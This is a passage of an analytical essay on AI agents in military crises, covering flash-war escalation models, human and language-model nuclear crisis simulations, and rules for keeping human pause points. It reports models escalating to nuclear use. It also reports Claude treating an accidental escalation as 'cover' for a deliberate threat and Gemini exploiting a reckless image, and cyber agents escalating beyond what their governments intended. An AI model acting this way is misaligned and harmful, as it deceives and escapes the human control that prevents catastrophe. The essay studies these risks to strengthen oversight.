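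Drones are moving in the same direction. Scharre roughly estimates that the 10,000 or so drones on the front lines in Ukraine need about 10,000 people to fly them, but one person could eventually send out a swarm of 100 with a single instruction. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could chase and strike a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). An officer launching a swarm of 100 would have one chance to notice that the enemy had started to withdraw, before the drones left, instead of the 100 chances that come with approving each strike separately.

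### Machines finish several exchanges before anyone is briefed

Scharre says Russian cyberattacks have sometimes taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. The agent in the invented case needed ninety seconds to trace the intrusion and wipe the server. If the rival's agent is just as quick and the minister's staff need ten minutes to brief her, the two agents will have carried out six more attacks by the time she hears of the first.

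Scharre fears that a whole war could work like this. He described a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and returned to the idea in the interview. He argues that reacting faster than an enemy is an advantage, so once one side automates, the other has to keep up, even if it would rather leave people in charge. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. As both sides speed up, their forces start reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs did in May 2010. An exchange can halt trading, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war.

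He expects this to take 30 or 40 years on the physical battlefield but to happen much sooner in cyberspace. He says the pace of AI progress keeps surprising him, so the estimate of 30 or 40 years is a loose guess.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how smaller conflicts can draw in great powers on opposite sides. None of the Cold War's proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute partly to leaders having hours to make decisions and partly to great powers' freedom to restrain or disown the forces they backed. They think autonomous systems could erode both.

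### One side's response is the other side's trigger

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs that set prices by reacting to each other. Within weeks, the programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). Eventually one of the sellers intervened. Nobody had bought the book, so the mistake did no damage.

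*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a military scenario in which millions of drones guard the borders between hostile countries. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by writing stricter defence policies directly into the drones. Then one side violates a boundary, and the automatic response crosses a deeper boundary on the other side. The cycle continues until almost everyone is dead. The scenario doesn't explain why nobody manages to switch the drones off, which makes its ending hard to accept. The beginning is more believable, because leaders in a dispute often tighten their orders to show resolve.

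Agents that learn from experience could make the cycle worse. In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, imagines one state using a cyber agent to attack and another using one to defend. The attacker learns that more aggressive intrusions get further into the network. The defender learns that striking back protects the network better than blocking does. Each agent becomes more aggressive as it gets better at its job, though neither government has asked for escalation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors that arise when agents interact.

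### Agents share an error

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a computer system called VRYAN that estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its officers on whether they brought in information, so they kept sending reports, many of them bogus. Many reports could therefore point to an attack without any of them being independent evidence of one.

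AI agents could agree with one another for a similar reason. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models. The data will probably make those models better at recognising Russian equipment, but models trained on the same recordings may also make the same mistakes. Suppose only soldiers drive a certain kind of lorry near the Ukrainian front, but farmers drive it in another country. Several armies' agents could mistake the farmers for troops, and an officer who asked an ally to check would get the same wrong answer.

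Rivals' agents can also share an error if both sides build them on the same freely downloadable model. Both agents might, for example, treat a routine network scan as the start of an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the analyst James Johnson's warning that training on human data risks "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapons. Military planners on both sides tend to assume the worst about each other, and agents that learned from their writing might do the same.

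### Nobody is left who can take over

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were trying to work out what was wrong with a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people. The Forge uses the accident to show what can happen when automation turns people from operators into monitors. The pilots knew how to fly and could have taken over at any time, but they had stopped watching.

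An armed force that relies on agents could lose its skills as well as its attention. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that governments that completely trusted an AI warning system might employ fewer watch officers or none, leaving no one to doubt a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The firms that switched to trading by hand in May 2010 could follow only a few shares. Similarly, if a cyber command left its routine work to agents for five years, its officers would still have the authority to take over, but too few might know how. This would be hard to notice before a crisis, because the agents would cope well on ordinary days and each cut in staff would look reasonable.

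### Ten minutes of escalation in a simple model

A simple model can illustrate how speed affects the outcome, though nobody has measured its inputs.

Each side answers a provocation with one that is *g* times as large. If the first act has a size of 1, the other side's answer has a size of *g*, and the reply to that has a size of *g*². This completes one full exchange, which takes a time *t*. If people need a time *T* to review what is happening, the agents complete *T*/*t* exchanges before anyone steps in. By then the force in play has grown by a factor of

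(*g*²)^(*T*/*t*)

If *g* = 1.2, agents complete an exchange every minute, and human review takes ten minutes, then ten exchanges take place before the review is finished. Each exchange multiplies the force by 1.44, so ten multiply it about 38-fold. People who were just as aggressive but completed only one exchange every ten minutes would have increased the force by 44% in the same time.

| Size of each answer relative to the act before it (*g*) | Force after 2 exchanges | Force after 10 exchanges |
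|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 3,325 |

*The first act has a size of 1.*

When *g* is 0.9, ten exchanges shrink the force to about an eighth, so fast agents calm the quarrel sooner than slow ones would. Speed hastens escalation or de-escalation, whichever the orders already tend to produce. The middle column shows the force if both sides must stop after two exchanges and wait for a person. When *g* is 1.2, the force only doubles.

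Small errors of judgment can cause a large escalation. Suppose both governments order a strictly equal response, so that *g* should be 1, but each agent overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20%. The real value of *g* is then 1.2, and the force grows 38-fold instead of staying level.

The model leaves out several things that would slow a real conflict. A standing order can cap the force an agent may use. If the cap were four times the force of the first act, the force in the main example would reach it after about four minutes and stay there. Weapons are also limited. A ship carries only so many missiles, and a way of breaking into a network may stop working once the victim discovers it. A government can also answer a large attack with a small one as a signal, which a constant *g* doesn't allow for.

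The model also understates the risk because it leaves out other possibilities. Escalation can come in jumps, as when a cyberattack leads to an air strike, and the person who finally reviews the exchange may order a heavier attack instead of stopping it.

### Orders that are safe alone and unsafe together

Whether a conflict escalates in the model depends on both sides. If one side responds with 1.3 times the force used against it and the other with 0.7 times, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.91, and the conflict dies down. Two governments could each build an agent that responds with 1.3 times the force, test it against a simulated opponent that responds with 0.7 times, and approve it because the conflict died down in every test. If the two agents faced each other, each exchange would multiply the force by 1.69, and ten exchanges would multiply it about 190-fold.

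A pair of pricing rules can go wrong in the same way. In an invented example, one seller's program prices a book 1% below its competitor's price. The other seller doesn't have the book and would need to buy it from the first, so its program charges 25% more than the first seller does. If the competitor's price is fixed, either rule sets a sensible price and stops. But when the programs react to each other, the price rises by about 24% each round, and a $50 book passes $1 million after 47 rounds.

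Two booksellers could discover this by running their programs together for an afternoon, but hostile militaries have strong reasons to avoid such a test. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test such encounters beforehand or foresee all their outcomes. A government that offered its agent for a joint test would show its rival what triggers the agent and how to fool it. The result might also soon be out of date, since each government could change its agent's orders the next day or in the first hour of a crisis.

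SIPRI adds that agents based on language models may respond differently to the same input, so even a successful test would not guarantee how they would behave later. It also found no framework that required or enabled AI companies to test their agents against one another's. Rival militaries would probably find such testing even harder to arrange.

A defence ministry working alone can run its agent against a copy, which would have exposed the agent that answers at 1.3. It can also test its agent against a range of invented opponents, including reckless ones. These tests could reveal many dangerous orders, but they can't show that an order is safe against a rival whose behaviour nobody predicted.

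### Ships, troops and missiles still take time to move

Scharre accepts that the flash-war argument has physical limits, because AI will not make missiles or aircraft much faster. He says a missile might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missile salvos several hours, and even a rapid ground invasion at least days. These limits matter most where moving a weapon takes longer than deciding to use it. The table applies the model to four kinds of clash, with *g* at 1.2 and ten minutes for human review.

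| Kind of clash | Time for a full exchange | Exchanges before review ends | Growth in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agents | 1 minute (assumed) | 10 | 38-fold |
| Drone swarms 2 km apart, flying at 20 metres a second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 3 | 3-fold |
| Missiles with a 20-minute flight | 40 minutes | None | None |
| Ground forces | Days | None | None |

The objection is strong for ground forces and weak for computer networks. When forces are close to each other, its strength depends on the distance between them. Altmann and Sauer describe two drone swarms facing each other during a crisis. The swarms' software has only a split second to react to signs of an attack, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket. Altmann and Sauer add that this danger arises only if both sides have such weapons.

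Whether the objection holds for missiles depends on what triggers a launch. In the table, each side waits for a missile to land before it responds. If an agent is allowed to launch on warning, both sides could have missiles in the air within a few minutes, however long the flight takes.

A fast conflict between AI agents could also set off a slower, conventional one. If two cyber agents damaged a network that carries missile warnings, its owner might think an attack was coming. Leaders would still have time to think while ships and aircraft moved, but they would know less about what was happening.

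### Leaders can withhold the most dangerous authority

Governments don't have to give an agent every power they have. Horowitz argues that leaders usually avoid tying their hands in a conflict that may escalate, and that militaries want effective weapons they can control. He thinks countries confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are the least likely to use AI in dangerous ways. This objection is convincing for those countries' nuclear weapons.

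It is much weaker for cyber operations, where speed is the reason for using an agent. In 2016 Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He then conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. The model's exchanges also take the least time in cyber and electronic warfare.

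Leaders who keep the most dangerous decision for themselves may still lose control of the events that lead up to it. Scharre imagines the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous aircraft, drone boats and automated missile defences. If one of them shot something down, public anger could make it hard for leaders to back down, even though none of them had ordered the shot. He admits that there are no real historical examples of accidental war, although there have been many miscalculations.

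Horowitz worries that fast conventional wars could push governments towards launch on warning or predelegation, but he also points out that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeats. This counterargument is reasonable for countries whose nuclear forces would survive such a defeat, but weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, a complication he acknowledges.

### Faster analysis can lengthen the time left to decide

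AI could also give people more time. Commanders spent six minutes on the false alarm of November 1979, and one estimate gave the president three to seven minutes. If software had cut the commanders' time to two minutes, the president would have had seven to eleven. Horowitz similarly argues that detecting a launch faster could "buy back time" for whoever has to decide how to respond.

Scharre suggests training a program to argue that an alarm is false. It could prompt officers to check whether somebody had loaded a training tape, launched a research rocket or overlooked a broken sensor. He opposes a program that estimates the probability of an attack, because nobody could check its accuracy against real attacks. If it reported a 70% chance, its explanation might not reflect how it reached that figure.

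The argument that AI gives people more time to decide is strongest for missile warning, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and any minutes saved on analysis are left for the decision. A cyber exchange has no such deadline, so faster analysis may just bring forward the next attack. Battlefield commanders may also prefer to use the saved time to shoot sooner. Scharre says the US Army wants to shorten the hours it takes to get a target from a satellite image to the artillery, perhaps eventually to minutes.

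Even for missile warning, the benefit depends on how much people trust the software. Horowitz expects them to trust a new technology too much at first and then, after it has improved, perhaps too little. A government that dismissed its watch officers during that early period would no longer have the people best able to use the few minutes it had gained.

### An agent may be calmer than a frightened officer

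People under threat make mistakes, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner. According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could wait longer before returning fire because it has no fear or instinct to protect itself. A commander can order an uncrewed boat not to shoot until something hits it, which would be a hard order to give a crew.

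Losing a machine also seems to provoke less anger. The Forge describes war games and surveys in which Erik Lin-Greenberg found that military officers tended to retaliate less aggressively after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Uncrewed forces might therefore lower the model's *g*.

But drones may also invite more provocations. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. Jonathan Panter, an analyst cited in The Forge, thinks Russian commanders probably expected no severe response because no American lives were at risk. A sea or border full of drones could therefore have more incidents, even if each one led to a milder response.

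The case for the calm machine also depends on clear orders. Scharre gives an example of guidance that a human officer can follow: "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." This doesn't cover what to do if a rival's ship turns off its lights and comes closer, but an officer understands what her government wants to avoid. Scharre grants that AI systems might understand this too, but doubts they would do so reliably. Simulated crises can partly test whether he is right.

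Restraint is easiest to delegate to an AI agent when its orders are narrow and the machine it controls, such as a drone, is expendable. In cyber defence, waiting can do much more harm than the loss of a drone, because an intruder may finish wiping a ministry's logistics system while the agent is still confirming what it has detected.

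## What do people and AI models do when a simulated crisis gives them minutes?

A pause point prevents harm only if somebody uses it well, and real nuclear alarms are too rare to show how often people do. So researchers have put students, officials, survey participants and AI models into simulated crises and recorded what they chose.

### A few minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. The "biscuit" is the card that carries the president's launch codes. The player takes the oath as president, learns of an incoming nuclear strike, and must decide whether to fire the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

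Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes trying a crisis simulation in a Washington hotel. Three sheets of paper on the president's desk listed his options. The mildest would kill at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. He struggled to concentrate on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from screens. The simulation lasted less than 15 minutes. Everyday Ambassador's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, gives the time for the decision itself as seven or eight minutes, slightly more than Brzezinski expected President Carter to have.

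Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton SGS, the university program that supported the project. Everyday Ambassador reports that two-thirds of the players launched and many escalated the conflict, even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Some press accounts instead say that 90% of 79 participants launched. The two figures may describe different groups, since a Princeton SGS seminar notice mentions one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt (2025) placed transcripts of the players' actions and interviews in a public archive under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release delayed until December 2025. Other researchers should be able to use the transcripts to settle the number.

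Weiner's explanation is that people under pressure fall back on the language and habits they have learned, so they try to protect military assets before they think about human survival. Emotion may also contribute. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that emotional responses and cognitive biases can distort nuclear decisions and lower the threshold for escalation.

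The simulation gave players authority and a little time, but apparently not much information. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers compared NORAD's screens with data straight from the sensors and found no missiles. A player who suspects a false alarm can't call a radar station to check. Most players had presumably never rehearsed the decision either, but this may make them more like real presidents if Lowther and McGiffin are right that presidents skip the regular nuclear exercises.

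The three sheets of paper may also have affected the result, because every option Borger found on the desk was a strike.

### Adding an option to the menu

A president can always decline to launch a nuclear strike, but advisers may not mention that option. In a survey experiment, Weiner tested whether people would think of it themselves. Some participants chose among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined when the option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Weiner said that some people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose "no launch" instead. She concludes that they had wanted to decline all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask.

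The psychologist Paul Slovic worked with Weiner on the study. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, reports that many people choose "no launch" when they can see that option, and most choose some form of retaliation when they can't, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Neither account gives percentages, and Slovic still listed the study as a manuscript in early 2026, so the size of the effect is unclear.

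The experiment may also exaggerate the problem. A survey respondent given three options may assume she has to pick one, whereas a president knows he doesn't have to choose from a list. Weiner would answer that a frightened president might forget this, which is plausible but hard to test on calm people.

A larger survey, with published numbers, shows that the menu of options can also make people more likely to choose a nuclear strike. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States would win the ground war but lose soldiers, and it could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Participants chose between continuing the ground war and the strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one group's version and two million in the other's. Everyone then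 learned of a revised plan with two possible targets, and chose again among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one.

| Strike offered in the first question | Support for that strike | Support for either strike when both were on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

In the second group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, about one in five of those who had at first rejected nuclear use. The smaller strike now looked better because it was presented beside a worse one. One participant wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

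The published results don't fit well with Scientific American's account of this as the decoy effect, in which shops add an unattractive product to make another look like good value. The real test of a decoy is the first group, which already had the smaller strike and then saw the larger one added, and its support for nuclear use barely moved. After seeing the two death tolls side by side, 36 people in that group gave up on bombing altogether and 45 moved to the larger strike. Adding a milder option did raise support for nuclear use. A planner who adds a "limited" strike to a president's list to give him more choice could therefore make him more likely to use a nuclear weapon at all.

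Support also depended on how many American soldiers the strike would save. When the survey gave no number, about one person in seven chose the bomb. At 100 soldiers, more than one in five did, and at 40,000 soldiers, half supported the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues also counted how many of eight punitive views each person held, such as support for the death penalty. The most punitive participants were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a strike. Republicans supported strikes more often than Democrats, but most of that gap disappeared among people with equally punitive views.

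Nobody in this survey faced a deadline or an incoming attack, so it provides little evidence about panic. It does show that people with plenty of time can choose differently because the list of options has changed. Giving a leader another ten minutes would not remove that influence, and whoever writes the list, whether a staff officer or a program that drafts options for one, shares in the decision.

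### Advice from a machine

A program can influence a decision by listing options or by recommending an answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of recommendations on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge leaned towards automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

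If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course on an AI system could make their pauses less useful, because it might leave them with the level of knowledge at which people trust the system too much. But the participants were members of the public who lost nothing if they answered wrongly. An officer who has read about the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner might be more careful, or might be too busy to take more care.

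Wargames with human players add an opponent. In 1983 the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game like that can reveal a danger nobody had taken seriously, but it can't show how likely the danger is. *Play to prevent* recommends studying AI with experimental wargames, in which researchers run a crisis repeatedly and change one thing at a time.

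The few games on AI and escalation have produced different results. In a RAND game reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes later CSIS crisis games in which varying what players knew about a rival's AI made little difference to how far they escalated. These results are compatible, because RAND's players had to cope with fast machines acting during the crisis, while CSIS tested the effect of what players believed about a rival's capabilities. Knowing that a rival has AI agents may frighten people less than strategists expect, even if the agents are dangerous once they start to act.

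### Twenty-one games between three models

The earliest tests of language models in crises date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. In a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario strongly affected them.

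In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in all, and every turn had the same steps.

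1. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own weaknesses.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The game carried out both sides' actions at the same time. Occasionally it replaced an action with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or a disobedient officer. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

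The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached four levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are very high, but two features of the game inflate them. Payne scored each action, with 450 for the first tactical use of nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 for all-out war. The column for tactical use counts any score of 450 or more, so a model that went straight from conventional fighting to a strategic threat would apparently count as having used a nuclear weapon even though it had not fired one.

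The accident rule also caused two of the three all-out wars by escalating GPT-5.2's moves beyond what it had chosen. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a large but limited nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". In the other, it had chosen a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Once a player climbs to the second-highest rung, any accidental escalation means all-out war, and a real leader would face the same danger.

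Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, while in the other twelve the crisis had to end by a set time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. In a game about the survival of a regime, it held back for 18 turns and then launched its nuclear campaign on the last turn, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces.

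GPT-5.2 would have looked almost too peaceful in a safety test without a deadline. Payne concludes that researchers should test models under different time limits. That seems right, although his experiment can't isolate the effect of time because, as he acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. The deadlines were also set in turns, and the models had as long as they needed to write their assessments on each turn, so the pressure came from the prospect of losing for good at a known point. In Weiner's simulation, by contrast, the clock reduced the time a person had to think.

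Eight of the 30 available actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. Nuclear threats did little to sway opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

Several times, the models treated an accidental escalation as an opportunity, whereas a human leader might have telephoned the rival to explain. Claude wrote that its accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, and Gemini planned to benefit from having seemed more reckless than it was.

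Payne describes the models as having personalities, with Claude as a "calculating hawk" and Gemini as a "madman". Some of this came from his instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Several of Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool come from games in which it played that leader. The difference between the models is probably real, since they all received the same kind of briefing, but a model told to play a reckless leader is partly following instructions when it behaves recklessly.

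Each model also played against itself, which bears on the earlier worry about orders that are safe alone but unsafe together. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns. Two rivals who built their agents on the same model could therefore get a very short crisis or a very long one, depending on the model. This result is only suggestive, because each model played itself only once.

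### The same model in a multiple-choice test

Six months later, another team tested GPT-5.2 and got much calmer results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, each model recommended one of five courses of action to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the order of the answers, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

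All eight models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. So a model that is usually cautious can still occasionally recommend something extreme, which an average would hide.

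GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain why it reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games but recommended it in under 2% of Jensen's answers. Part of the explanation is repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use with a probability of 1.9% on each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

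1 − (1 − 0.019)^16 ≈ 26%

This is still far below 64%. But Payne's column also seems to count some threats, and threats and use together made up at least 8% of every model's answers in the benchmark. At 8% a turn, the chance of at least one threat or use in 16 turns is about 74%. That figure assumes the turns are independent, but one nuclear threat makes the next more likely. Payne's opponents also hit back, while Jensen's scenarios ended after a single answer. The calculation shows only that a low rate per answer is less reassuring than it looks for an agent that will make many decisions in one crisis.

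The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same question agreed on escalation in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a model for advice only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation. Asking several times would take a little longer and reveal the disagreement, but it wouldn't help if the model were consistently wrong. Of the eight models, Gemini was both the most consistent on escalation and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

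On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models often referred to them. In a sample of the answers for China, for example, a quarter cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But an American program that simulates a North Korean decision could overstate the likelihood of an attack, and officials might plan around the result.

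Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate of nuclear answers by about four percentage points for GPT-5.2 and eight for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Five of the eight models showed no significant change. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and asks whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint.

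Like Weiner, Jensen and colleagues tested what happened when the decision-maker could reject the listed options. They repeated a small sample of the questions, adding "None of the above" and a space for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. They mostly proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The result isn't closely comparable with Weiner's, because the original options for escalation already let the models recommend doing nothing.

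### Are the models more aggressive than people?

| Study | Who decided | Time pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiner and Kütt | Students and policy professionals | Minutes | About two-thirds launched, by one account |
| Slovic, Peterson and colleagues | 2,957 American adults | None | 28% to 40% chose a nuclear strike, depending on the menu |
| Payne | Three AI models | A final turn in 12 of 21 games | 64% to 86% of games reached the level of nuclear use |
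| Jensen and colleagues | Eight AI models | None | Under 2% of answers on escalation chose nuclear use |

The rows in this table describe different decisions, so comparing two of them doesn't show whether machines are more dangerous than people. Weiner's players were answering a reported nuclear attack, while Slovic's participants were considering using a nuclear weapon first in a war their country was already winning. Payne's models had to win a contest. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human answers to their questions.

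Lamparth and colleagues ran the only one of these studies in which people and models faced the same crisis. They concluded that the models *can* be more aggressive than the experts, a weaker claim than Payne's summary that the models were "significantly more aggressive". Their scenario also had no nuclear options. So there is little direct evidence that a current model would escalate more than a trained officer, and none of this work shows that it would escalate less.

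Across the studies, the way the decision was set up had a large effect on the result. People changed their choice when a milder strike or a "no launch" option appeared, and GPT-5.2 played very differently when its game had a deadline. This weakens the argument that an AI agent would be steadier than a frightened human. A machine has no fear, but its choices can still change greatly depending on how an anxious staff officer words an order.

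A more basic weakness of the experiments is that nobody could die. Some players in virtual reality may launch to see what happens, and others may hold back because they know that a researcher is watching. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game, since a prompt about two invented superpowers is easy to recognise as one. They have learned from a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, including Thomas Schelling's. Payne counts it as a success that they reasoned like Schelling, but they may have been reproducing what strategists write about such games, which would not show how they would act on a live network.

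Games also tend to reward action. Every one of Payne's contests produced a winner, and a side that was losing when the last turn came had lost for good. A real government that loses a disputed province can survive, negotiate and try again in ten years. It also has to live with the fallout if it uses nuclear weapons, while a model's game ends. A player with nothing to lose after the final turn has a good reason to gamble on it, so some of GPT-5.2's sudden aggression may have been a sensible response to bad rules. A government could accidentally give an agent the same incentive outside the laboratory. For example, an order to "stop the intrusion before 06:00" sets a final turn and leaves out the consequences the country would face afterward.

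Neither set of tests let the models wait for better information or hand the decision to a person, though whether to do so is the most important choice for an agent with a standing order. Payne's ladder and Jensen's menu offered actions that a state could take, and the models had to pick one. The results therefore don't show whether an agent that wiped a server in every game would have telephoned the duty officer if allowed, or whether a model that looked restrained on a five-item menu would ever do so.

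## Which design rules keep a pause in an automated response?

An agent can wait for better information, or hand a decision to a person, only if its orders allow it to. In another invented case, a state owns twelve communications satellites and four ground stations that carry traffic for its army and ambulances. An AI agent guards them under a one-line standing order: "If anyone attacks the network, disable the source by the fastest effective means." The agent can move traffic between satellites, change encryption keys, disconnect a ground station from the network, and break into foreign computers.

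The order has no end date or size limit, and it never requires the agent to ask anyone. Armies, exchanges and AI companies have tried many of the rules that could restore its pause points.

### Who may approve what, and for how long

One rule requires separate orders for alert, preparation and execution, so that approving one stage never approves the next. Soviet launch procedure had such a break, since the leaders' preliminary command connected the launch channels without ordering anyone to fire. The separation fails if a machine can go from one stage to the next without a separate order. In April 2003 an American officer readied a Patriot battery that was still in automatic mode, and it fired. Even when the separation holds, the preparations can frighten a rival who can't see that the final order is missing, as Russia's mobilization frightened Germany in 1914.

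Authority can also be set to expire unless a person renews it. Eisenhower's letters allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons outlasted his presidency, because Kennedy neither cancelled nor reissued them. If the letters had expired with Eisenhower's term, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to renew them.

Renewal of an authorization should depend on fresh evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models. A renewal date is also a good time for the inspection that Baum and colleagues recommend, in which the person responsible reads the agent's logs and reasons and then revises its rules. An officer might find that the satellite agent had treated eleven routine network scans as attacks that week, and narrow its definition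 of an attack.

An order with a short term rests on more recent evidence but needs more signatures. An order that expires every eight hours needs 1,095 renewals a year, and by the second month the officer may be signing without reading. The order could also expire during an attack, when she can't renew it because she is busy or dead.

Governments can limit advance approval to small acts that somebody can undo. Security software already locks accounts on this basis. The satellite agent could have standing permission to move traffic, because an operator can move it back, but not to wipe a foreign computer. Restarting one computer is easy, but technicians had to repair by hand many of the 8.5 million computers hit by the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. The order should therefore define "reversible" by stating how long a repair may take, and engineers should test whether they can meet that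 limit. A government that follows this rule has no automatic way to hit back, so it gives up whatever deterrence automatic retaliation would have provided.

### Limits on speed and size

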